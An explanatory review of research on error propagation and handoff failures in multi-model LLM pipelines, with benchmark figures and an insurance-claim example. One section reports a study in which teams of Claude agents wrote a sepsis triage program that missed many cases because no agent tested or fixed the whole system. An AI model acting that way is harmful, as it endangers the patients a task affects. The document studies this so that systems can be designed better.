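An upstream error can also spoil an answer that the downstream model would have gotten right. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a downstream model a question and all the evidence it needed, with and without an upstream model's answer. Across five benchmarks, the five downstream models tested could solve 2,667 cases alone. Showing them the upstream answer turned 297 of these (11%) into errors, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 reversals that Gong and colleagues examined, the downstream model had adopted the upstream model's specific wrong answer.

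On database questions, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers after reading the message but only 2 after a second attempt without it, so the extra attempt alone does not explain the losses. Having the model answer before it saw the message didn't prevent the problem, and neither did instructing it to prioritize the evidence. In many of its written reasoning traces, the model cited the right evidence but still gave the wrong answer.

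*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models openly reject a wrong claim much more often when the prompt attributes it to a user or a tool instead of to their own earlier thoughts. But their final answers weren't clearly more accurate, so a component's objection to an error isn't good evidence that it has avoided the error.

Some wrong messages helped the downstream model. As the upstream model, Kimi K2.6 answered 87 questions wrongly in one set that required several steps of reasoning. On the 18 that the downstream model could solve alone, Kimi's messages lowered the downstream model's score by 22.8 points. On the other 69, they raised it by 19.1 points. When a wrong message helped, the correct answer usually appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, though not as its conclusion. Scoring Kimi on its own would count all 87 answers as failures, including those that helped the downstream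 model.

Downstream models also differ greatly in how well they resist bad input. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 models wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically dropped by 10% to 20%. On 653 puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, these four models had scored almost the same without a draft:

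| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% |

Testing these models only on clean input would give a builder little reason to prefer any of them. When they are given a wrong draft, the best and worst are 15 points apart, and GPT-OSS-120B moves from last place to a narrow first. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. *Pigeonholing* (2026), a related test of seven open-weight models on hard science questions, found that more than three-quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

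The strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested were much more robust to a wrong draft. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.1% and left Gemini 3 Pro's unchanged at 98.8%. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. But on another set of problems, GPT-5 lost about 6 points. Newer models may do better, but a builder who uses small models to save money can't count on the same robustness.

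A model's own mistakes can have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the numbers they needed and told them which one to add to a running total at each turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. The formula's constant *p* therefore overestimates such a model's accuracy on later turns, because one error makes the next more likely.

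Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. Cheng's models also reasoned at length, yet wrong drafts still affected most of them. One likely explanation is that Sinha's reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, while Cheng's were told to study the draft. A pipeline component is usually more like Cheng's models, since it has to read the upstream output to do its job.

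### How errors spread through larger systems

Kim and colleagues estimated an "error amplification" factor for several ways of organizing agents. The failure rates below come from the average success rates in their paper.

| Organization | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Coordinator directs the other agents | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Coordinator, plus some direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% |
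| Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs | 17.2 | 63.0% |

The factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra work results from coordination failures, based on the text the agents generate. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails more than half the tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks fail, and the averages in the table suggest an even smaller increase for most of the groups. After they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, the factor did not significantly predict success. The group with the highest factor also isn't a pipeline, because its agents never see one another's work.

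In a sequence of agents, an error can pass through several steps before it has a visible effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. The distance depended on the kind of error. In one collection of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5, although there were only ten misread observations.

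Builders may be able to predict some of this by testing components individually. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents responded to errors in their input, then combined the measurements to forecast the effects on the whole system. Across six kinds of workflow, the forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the effects directly. All the agents ran on Qwen models, so the method needs testing on systems that mix models from different companies.

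### Why agents in a team don't check

An agent may be able to catch an error but not look for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* follows up on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained to behave safely on their own could behave less safely as a team.

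In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating enough of the test patients to reach 95% would cost more than $1,400 per patient on average. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders that had no direct contact with one another. All the agents in a team used the same model.

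With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Incompatible models can't be the cause, because each team used only one model.

The transcripts suggest that many teams never found out what their program did, though the two goals conflict and a team could in principle have chosen to save money at the patients' expense. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the teams did all three less often than the single agent. A coder could finish its own module correctly without finding out that the whole program was sending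 sepsis patients home.

Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, and it fell to 4 points after a regression accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. These behaviors therefore account for about 84% of the gap, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance.

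Adding review did not consistently close the gap, even when the researchers prompted reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both caught 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams and did slightly better than the single agent. A safety lead alone added 26 points on average, but the benefit varied between models. The specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they did not test more. On the recommender task, the combination brought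 every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent.

The study covers only Claude models, and its teams worked on shared files instead of passing work along a fixed sequence. But many pipeline prompts create the same conditions. If the insurer tells its analyst only to apply the policy to the note, no component is assigned to check whether the note is right.

### Checks that contain errors, and where to put them

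Kim and colleagues also found that checks can reduce errors. Systems in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. When agents worked separately, with no checks, errors rose by 4.6%. The design that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents made more numerical errors than a single agent, so more communication wasn't always better.

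*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that clear roles and accountable handoffs reliably improved accuracy, while pipelines without them did worse than a competent single model. But even the strong structured pipelines matched or beat only the weaker single models. Most of the failures that later steps couldn't repair began with a bad plan in the first step. On the benchmarks where the paper discusses GPT-4o's results as planner, the model introduced errors in 11% to 40% of cases, so there were many errors for an early check to catch.

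A checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems, and each model's judgments were correct more often than its steps were. This is encouraging, but the standard is low, because a checker that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver was.

A check at the end of a pipeline may come too late. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models how false claims survive as successive agents rewrite them. The probability that a false claim goes uncorrected rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between stages to 89.3% at the last. A final check reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the earlier rewriting had removed the information needed to verify them. The insurer would do better to check the reader's note against the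 original documents than to proofread the letter to the customer.

Checks also make mistakes of their own. If a check spoils a share *e* of correct notes and repairs a share *k* of wrong ones, it improves the notes only when

(1 − *a*)*k* > *ae*.

Reader A is right 95% of the time, so a check that spoils 1% of its correct notes has to repair more than 19% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy overall. For reader B, the threshold is 9%. Since stronger models' errors are also harder to detect, a check that helps a weak reader could make a strong reader's notes worse.

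Gong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they considered removing suspicious upstream messages. On database questions, where the upstream model was wrong 61% of the time, removal helped if at least 66% of the removed messages were wrong. On another set of questions, where the model was wrong only 13% of the time, the threshold was 94%.

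## What is lost or garbled at handoffs

Two components can each do their job well and still produce a bad result together. The reader may write an accurate note and the analyst may be good at applying policies, but the decision also depends on what reaches the analyst and how the analyst interprets it. Bedi and colleagues attributed their best-of-breed system's poor diagnoses to information being lost or misread between models, although the tests its gatherer left out are a better explanation.

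A handoff can lose content, such as when the reader leaves out the plumber's remark about the dripping hose. The format can also be unusable. If the reader adds a friendly sentence above a set of data fields, the program that loads the fields may crash. Or the two components may interpret the same words differently. If the reader enters the day the customer found the water as the "date of loss", and the analyst treats it as the day the leak began, the analyst may apply the wrong year's policy. A crash is obvious, but after an omission or a misunderstanding, the pipeline keeps running and the customer gets a normal-looking letter.

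### Why a summary can't add information

Suppose 100 customers claim for burst hoses. In 80 cases the leak was sudden, and in 20 it was slow, which the policy excludes. The documents make clear which is which, but the reader's notes don't. A perfect analyst with the documents would decide all 100 claims correctly. With only the notes, all the claims look the same, so no analyst can do better than approving all of them and getting 80 right.

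The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this general. Let *Y* be the correct decision, *C* the documents and *M* a note produced from the documents alone. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before anyone reads anything, the uncertainty about a decision in this example is about 0.72 bits. The documents remove all of it and the notes remove none.

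In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela use the inequality to argue that one agent with the whole context should do at least as well as several agents that pass messages. Their proof is that an agent with the documents could always write the note itself, then ignore the documents and decide exactly as the analyst would, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the analyst's.

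This claim applies to the best possible decision-maker, and real models fall short of that. A model may overlook the plumber's remark on page 41 of a long claim file but use it correctly when it is the second line of a short note, even though the note contains less information. Tran and Kiela allow for this by supposing that a model effectively works from a damaged copy of its context. A message made from the original can then be more useful than the damaged copy without violating the inequality.

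Giving a step to a more knowledgeable model can also help later steps. If the reader's own knowledge includes the manufacturer's recall of this type of hose, the reader can add the recall to the note, and an analyst without that knowledge will decide better. The proof leaves out this case because an ideal analyst would already have that knowledge.

The inequality also applies to a handoff between two copies of the same model. It is a reason to use fewer handoffs or to pass more information in each one, but it can't explain why a pipeline of different models would do worse than a pipeline of identical ones. That gap would have to come from differences in what the models leave out or in how they interpret what they receive.

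### What splitting a question costs

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require a model to combine several facts. They used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each design had the same limit on reasoning text, and every agent within a design used the same model. The table shows accuracy averaged across the models and two question sets.

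| Design | Does a planner split the question? | Budget of 1,000 tokens | Budget of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Agents debate | No | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Agents have different roles | No | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Agents answer separately and a judge picks | No | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| Agents solve subtasks in parallel | Yes | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Agents solve steps in sequence | Yes | 37.9% | 38.7% |

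At the smaller budget, the single agent beat all five groups. At the larger one, the groups whose agents worked on the whole question had practically caught up, while the two that split it were still about 3 and 4 points behind. We would expect this pattern if splitting the question loses something that more reasoning can't restore. The planners may also simply have split some questions badly. (With only 100 tokens, several of the groups were ahead, but no design had room for useful reasoning.)

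The sequence of agents is the closest of these designs to a pipeline, and its errors give some idea of what was lost. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequence wrong 124 times, and the reverse happened 72 times. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, the sequence never came up with it. Its agents considered about twice as many names as the single agent and drifted away from what the question asked. So the agents seem to have lost track of the question's conditions more often than they dropped a correct answer they had found. The single agent also dropped correct answers in 9 of the 72 cases it lost, so this kind of error can happen without a handoff.

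Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B to find out when a group of agents does better than one. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequence of agents was clearly better. Both designs apparently worked from the same damaged text, so the sequence must have made better use of it. However, few pipelines receive text in which most of the words are random. A more realistic test added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, such as a long claim file might contain, and the single agent kept a smaller lead throughout.

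### Facts that nobody passes on

A component may fail to pass on a crucial fact even when it has room to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment based on the "hidden profile", a task that psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favor the wrong option, but each agent also has information of its own, and the combined evidence favors the right one.

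Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each of several Claude models. Groups of agents running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

The models performed almost equally well when each worked alone with all the evidence, so a component test would have given a builder no reason to prefer any of them. In groups, however, the best model was more than twice as accurate as the next best. Incompatibility between different companies' models can't explain the gap, because all of them were Claude models.

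Success requires an agent to recognize that its private information matters, and the others to give that information enough weight to change their minds. Research on human groups has found both failures: people don't mention what only they know, or they mention it but let it drop once the group seems to agree. Anthropic considers its results consistent with that research.

The first problem is worse in an insurer's pipeline, where the reader never receives the policy and so can't identify the plumber's remark as the detail that decides the claim. The analyst in a simple pipeline also can't query the reader, as agents in a discussion can query each other.

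Telling agents to take lone reports more seriously would help them catch more hidden facts, but it would also lead them to accept more false ones. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the weakest models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

### Output that the next program can't read

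Many handoffs pass through ordinary software, which tolerates much less variation in its input than a language model does. A program might accept the reader's note only in JSON, a standard text format for data.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how much formatting instructions affect accuracy by asking four models the same questions with five sets of instructions. The index is a model's accuracy with its best format minus its accuracy with its worst. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

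Phi-4's trouble with JSON came almost entirely from the formatting around its answers. The instructions were to return a JSON object without any Markdown, the markup that chat programs use for headings and code. But 85.3% of Phi-4's responses began with a code fence, the Markdown symbol that marks the start of a block of code. The scoring program could find an answer in only 2.8% of the responses, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

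A few lines of code could strip out the fences, so a builder who looked at the output would probably fix this quickly. The experiment also exaggerates the problem by limiting every response to 24 tokens, even though one of the formats asked for reasoning before the answer. All four models are now old and fairly small, and the largest was hardly affected.

Still, the result shows how a component score can overrate or underrate a model. If people grade Phi-4's answers by eye, it will look like a good choice for a step where the next program rejects nearly everything it writes. If the component test uses the strict program, the builder will discard a capable model over a problem that is easy to fix.

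A similar problem occurred in PhIDO, the chip-design system that Sharma and colleagues built. When asked to connect an interferometer (a device that splits and recombines light) to a coupler, Nemotron described the circuit in the required graph format but put comments outside the graph, where the drawing library couldn't process them. This isn't evidence that models from different companies misunderstand each other, because the example comes from a test of Nemotron, not from the version of PhIDO that mixed the best models, and the program that failed was ordinary software.

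### Prompts that suit one model better than another

When a language model receives the output, nothing crashes, but the format can still affect how well the model performs because the output becomes part of its prompt. Replacing the upstream reader will therefore change the format of the analyst's prompt as well as the facts in it.

Models can be sensitive to such changes. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between the examples in a prompt, changing nothing else. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by choosing the separator.

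GPT-4o's scores ranged even more widely, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with a question mark. But its average was 69.3%, so most separators lowered its score far less than the question mark did. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator to expect partly fixed the problem, raising its score by 14.2 points.

The best format depends on the model. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) tested 100 prompt styles on questions about tables, and the models differed both in which table format they read best and in how much the style mattered. Stronger models seem less sensitive to format, though it still affects them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work that compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that no format was best everywhere and that the effect was smaller for more capable models.

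A prompt that the builder refined for one model may also not suit a higher-scoring replacement, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, but generally by less. In a few cases they did worse than the prompt the optimization had started from.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a prompt optimized for one model mostly had no effect on another or did harm, with an average change in accuracy of −1.4%.
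- The results in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) are more encouraging. Out of 49 cases where one model borrowed another's optimized prompt to solve chess puzzles, accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 14.5% to 17.6% with a prompt from a weaker model.
- In *How Much Prompt Is Enough* (2026), a program cut the examples in prompts down to the minimum that a model needed. The shortened prompt from Gemma-2-9B worked on all five other models, and the one from Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of them.

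The content of the prompts probably explains some of the disagreement. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found that instructions about meaning carried over reliably from one model to another, while instructions about data structure and provider-specific formatting needed changes. An analyst's prompt that explains what counts as a gradual leak should therefore still work fairly well with a different model. Prompts that rely on one company's way of marking up data, or that an optimizer has shortened as much as possible, are riskier to reuse.

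### The chip designer's best-of-breed trial

PhIDO provides the most direct test of best-of-breed selection besides the clinical study. Sharma and colleagues ran seven models through the whole system, then built a version that used the best-scoring model for each step.

PhIDO's language models list the parts that a written request calls for, match each one to a catalog of 34 standard components, set the dimensions, and plan the connections. Ordinary software then produces the layout. The best-of-breed version listed parts better than the single-model versions, but its later steps performed the same or worse. It was worse at matching parts to the catalog than any single-model run, and it didn't succeed more often overall.

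Sharma and colleagues give three explanations, all of which concern the handoff.

1. Models differ in their sensitivity to the format and framing of a prompt, so one model's output may not be in a form that the next can use well.
2. Each model makes assumptions and follows a line of reasoning that it doesn't write down. When a different model takes over, it has to guess at them.
3. Models may use different names for parts and parameters, or different conventions for describing them. These differences can cause mistakes without triggering an error message.

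In several trials, the model that matched parts to the catalog failed to fit the previous model's list into PhIDO's template and produced a file with the wrong data fields.

Other failures came from misunderstood names. Nemotron failed every attempt at a straight waveguide, a channel that carries light, because it called the part "waveguide" and the catalog listed it as "straight". In another case, a design titled "90 Degree Waveguide Bend" contained one curved component. The file was complete and in the right format, but the model mistook the title for a part. It drew the curve and then attached a second component called "90 Degree Waveguide bend".

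However, most of the models made the title mistake in ordinary runs. Like the waveguide failure, it shows that a model can misread PhIDO's conventions even when the same model handles every step. The only evidence that mixing models made misunderstandings more common comes from the best-of-breed trial, which is described in just two paragraphs at the end of the supplement. There is no end-to-end success rate for the mixed version, no error rate for any of its steps, and no list of the models it used. Readers therefore can't tell how much worse it did than the best single model, or whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

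The comparison with "single-model" runs is also imperfect, because some of those runs mixed models from two companies. PhIDO checks the output of two steps against a schema, a formal description of the fields a file must contain and the type of data in each. OpenAI's models could do this directly, but for the other five models, PhIDO routed the output of those steps through GPT-4o.

In those runs, with Gemini-2.5-pro as the main model, Sharma and colleagues traced 46% of the failures at the first step to GPT-4o's output, which sometimes left out parts or confused a device with the pieces inside it. Despite these handoff errors, the combination had the highest success rate of all seven on the easier requests when given five attempts, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1, which worked without another model.

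Attrition bias in the step scores could also explain the trial's results without any handoff failures. It may have led to the wrong models being chosen and made the later steps look worse than they were. If a better first step let more of the difficult requests through, the next step would fail more often even with an equally good model. If most of those extra requests failed later on, the whole system would not improve, and in the trial it didn't. The files with the wrong fields suggest that some handoffs did fail, but the published results don't show how much of the decline those failures caused.

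### The invoice study

Poor output from an upstream component can also cost money without causing any wrong answers. Teo, in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, describes a 2026 master's project at MIT with a company that handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. One model read the documents, then an agent investigated invoice errors and either resolved them or passed them to a person. The project compared four configurations on the same 44 invoices.

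| Configuration | Resolved without a person |
|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model, premium document reader | 91% (40 of 44) |
| Budget models | 95% (42 of 44) |
| Mid-priced models chosen to work well together | 100% (44 of 44) |
| Strongest reasoning model, cheaper document reader | Not given |

The last configuration used a cheaper reader to save money. The reader's extracted text was messier, so the agent had to clean it up before starting on the invoice. Computation per invoice rose by roughly 68%, even though the agent was the same. Teo doesn't give the prices needed to tell whether the change still saved money.

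This is the most useful result for anyone building a pipeline, because only one component changed. Neither an accuracy test nor the data processing inequality would reveal the increase. The messy text may have contained everything the agent needed, but finding it took more work. The article gives no figures for individual invoices, so a few very bad documents could account for much of the increase.

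The ranking of the configurations got more attention in the article, and the evidence for it is weak. The mid-priced configuration resolved all 44 invoices and the premium one resolved 40, so the comparison rests on the four where they differ, all in favor of the mid-priced models. If the two were really equally good, each of the four would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance that all four go the same way is

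2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125,

or one in eight. Researchers usually want a figure below one in twenty, and that would have taken at least six invoices, all pointing in the same direction. Comparing the best and worst of several configurations makes a lucky gap more likely still. The perfect score isn't as impressive as it looks, either. A system that fails on 5% of invoices would get through 44 without a failure about 10% of the time, since 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10.

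Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and that the results are not a final ranking. But all four failures came from checking for duplicate invoices, which involved weighing five competing rules, so they are more informative than four random misses. The strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler one flagged. Hedging counted as a failure on these invoices, which had clearly defined errors, but on ambiguous ones, asking a person might be the right thing to do.

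The project also tried adding a supervisor that checked each output and could send work back. The supervised system was slower and used more computation than a simple fixed sequence, but it resolved the same invoices. Again, this may have been because the errors were so clear.

### Which remedy fixes which failure

Builders have several ways to make handoffs more reliable, but most of them address only one kind of failure.

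| Remedy | Missing content | Unusable format | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema for the output | Only if there is a field for it | Yes | Rarely |
| Program that checks values | Only if it can compare them with the source | Yes | Sometimes |
| Passing on the full record | Yes, if someone collected it | No | Sometimes |
| Written definitions and examples | Sometimes | No | Yes |

A schema is the standard solution to format problems. The strictest way to enforce one is to restrict the model as it writes, so it can't produce text that breaks the schema. Mehta recommends this for systems that depend on exact formats, but did not test it. This restriction would have kept Phi-4 from adding code fences.

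A schema would not have helped with the parts that GPT-4o left out in PhIDO, because a list with a missing part can still be valid. A schema can even cause omissions. If the insurer's form only has fields for the date, cause, rooms and sum, it has no place for the plumber's remark. Adding a required field for "signs of earlier damage" would fix that problem and make the reader look for such signs, but the insurer would have to know in advance that they matter.

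A checking program can also test whether the values make sense. It could reject a part called "waveguide" because the catalog has no such name, and send the file back with a list of the names that exist. It could also reject a repair dated before the leak. But a date of loss that is three weeks too late looks just like a correct one. To prevent that error, the insurer has to define the field in both prompts, preferably with an example in which the customer found the water long after the leak began.

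Passing on the full record is the most direct remedy for missing content, and the data processing inequality is the best argument for it. The analyst would receive the original documents along with the reader's note, or at least be able to consult them. But the analyst would then have more text to process and might overlook a remark in a long file, which is the problem the note was supposed to solve. Gong and colleagues found that even a model with all the evidence sometimes adopts an upstream model's wrong answer. In the clinical study, the full record didn't help when GPT-4o had never ordered the test.

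## Cases where combining different top models helps

The version of PhIDO that used the best model for each step succeeded no more often than the single-model versions, but a much larger study got better results with the same method. In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored 27 models on five jobs in five subjects, in 1.7 million evaluations. They then rebuilt four multi-agent systems with a top-scoring model for each job. The rebuilt systems nearly always beat versions that used one model throughout.

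### Four systems rebuilt with the top scorers

The five jobs were answering a question, revising a draft, combining several answers, planning the work, and judging whether an answer is right. Every model tested for a job received the same input. For example, each reviser worked on the same draft from the same model, and each combiner received the same three answers in the same order. Ye and colleagues scored each planner by having a fixed set of models carry out its plan and counting how often the final answer was right.

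These scores avoid two faults of the clinical study. In that study, each model diagnosed patients from information it had gathered itself, and the gathering score had almost no relation to accuracy. But many of the top models led by tiny margins. In planning for math problems, for example, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small tied at 65.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 64.7%.

Three of the rebuilt systems (AgentVerse, LLM-Debate and DyLAN) already existed. The fourth, X-MAS-Proto, was new and includes all five jobs. Ye and colleagues kept each system's roles and prompts and changed only the models. In the first experiment, they chose from four chatbots. The table shows average accuracy over the five subjects.

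| System | Best single model in every role | Top scorer in each role |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| LLM-Debate | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| DyLAN | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| X-MAS-Proto | 60.1% | 65.9% |

Across 20 pairings of a system with a subject, the rebuilt version beat the best single-model version in 16, tied in two and lost in two. The comparison is demanding because the best single model can differ from subject to subject, and a builder would learn which one was best only after the test.

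The largest gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, was with X-MAS-Proto, whose score rose from 82.0% to 90.4%. The scores imply a test of 250 problems, so the rebuilt version solved 21 more. It missed 24 and the original missed 45, so their results differed on at most 69 problems. The gain is therefore at least 2.5 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to luck.

### The gains on AIME

The second experiment combined a chatbot, Qwen2.5-72B, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The gains were much larger on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The last column comes from the paper's appendix.

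| System | Chatbot in every role | Reasoner in every role | Rebuilt version | The chatbot's role in the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 20.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | Assigning roles |
| LLM-Debate | 16.7% | 26.7% | 56.7% | None |
| DyLAN | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% | Ranking the agents |
| X-MAS-Proto | 23.3% | 0.0% | 70.0% | Planning |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. AgentVerse went from 6 correct answers to 15, and DyLAN from 12 to 19. DyLAN's gain of seven could be luck if its two versions solved rather different problems. However, all four systems improved, and on AIME 2025 the score rose from 13.3% to 46.7%.

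The reasoner answered 79.0% of the math questions correctly in the component tests, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain the all-reasoner versions' scores of 0%. In AgentVerse and X-MAS-Proto, the rebuilt version differs only in giving one role to the chatbot, and that change raised accuracy from 0% to 50% and 70%, respectively. The reasoner may have written plans that the software couldn't read, since no reasoner ranked among the top three planners in any subject. If so, choosing the best model for each role helped mainly by keeping the reasoner out of a role it was unsuited to.

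The LLM-Debate result is harder to interpret. According to the appendix, its rebuilt version for math uses the reasoner in both roles, so it is identical to the all-reasoner version, yet it scored 30 points higher. Across the two experiments, the appendix lists seven "mixed" systems that use one model throughout. All seven scored higher than the single-model versions they should match, by 0.8 to 30 points (median 5.6). Chance alone would put all seven differences in the same direction about once in 64 times. Either the appendix is wrong or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. A gap of 5.6 points is as large as most of the average gains in the chatbot experiment, so something other than mixing may account for part of those gains.

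Ye and colleagues mostly compared their choices with single-model versions. They tested other mixes only once, with five arbitrary assignments of X-MAS-Proto on MATH. Three did slightly better than the single-model versions, one did slightly worse than the best single-model version, and one scored 24.8%. The assignment based on component scores beat all five, but each of the five gave at least one role to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had scored 10.4% when it filled every role. None gave each role to the model with the second-highest component score for it. X-MAS therefore shows that choosing the top-scoring model for each role can beat using one good model everywhere, but not whether a combination of models with lower component scores would have done better.

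### A diagnosis team from three companies

Yuan and colleagues' test of a mixed team of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also supports combining models, although the models did not handle separate steps. The three "doctors" had the same instructions and took turns commenting on the whole case, for up to 13 turns, while o4-mini supervised. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first and how often it included the disease anywhere in its list.

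| | RareBench, first | RareBench, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first | DiagnosisArena, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Best team with one model as all three doctors | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Mixed team | **39.3%** | **61.4%** | **36.4%** | **49.1%** |

On RareBench, a collection of rare-disease cases, mixing models helped more with including the correct disease in the list of ten than with ranking it first. The mixed team ranked the disease first only 1.7 points more often than Gemini alone, but included it in the list about 4 points more often than the best one-model team. On DiagnosisArena, the mixed team beat the best one-model team by only one or two patients.

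The mixed team kept its advantage under some changes to the experiment. On the 40 hardest RareBench cases, Yuan and colleagues tried each of the three models as supervisor. The mixed team ranked the right disease first for 16 or 17 patients, compared with 11 to 14 for the best one-model team under the same supervisor. Scores were lower under a second grading method, which matched answers to standard disease names, but the mixed team still led on RareBench, 23.0% to 20.2%.

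In the main experiment, o4-mini supervised all the one-model teams, so the Gemini and Claude teams already contained models from two companies. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini scored 20.0% alone, but a team of three Geminis supervised by o4-mini scored 33.9%. Much of that improvement probably came from the supervisor, since o4-mini scored 32.1% alone. The published comparison may therefore understate the benefit of mixing models.

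Discussion could also lead the mixed team to a wrong diagnosis. On three of the four sets of cases, a comparison system found the right disease in roughly 7% to 14% of cases where the mixed team didn't. Yuan and colleagues describe a "consensus trap", in which two models give the same wrong diagnosis and their arguments lead the third to drop the right one. The mixed team still gained more cases than it lost.

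### Repeated answers from one strong model

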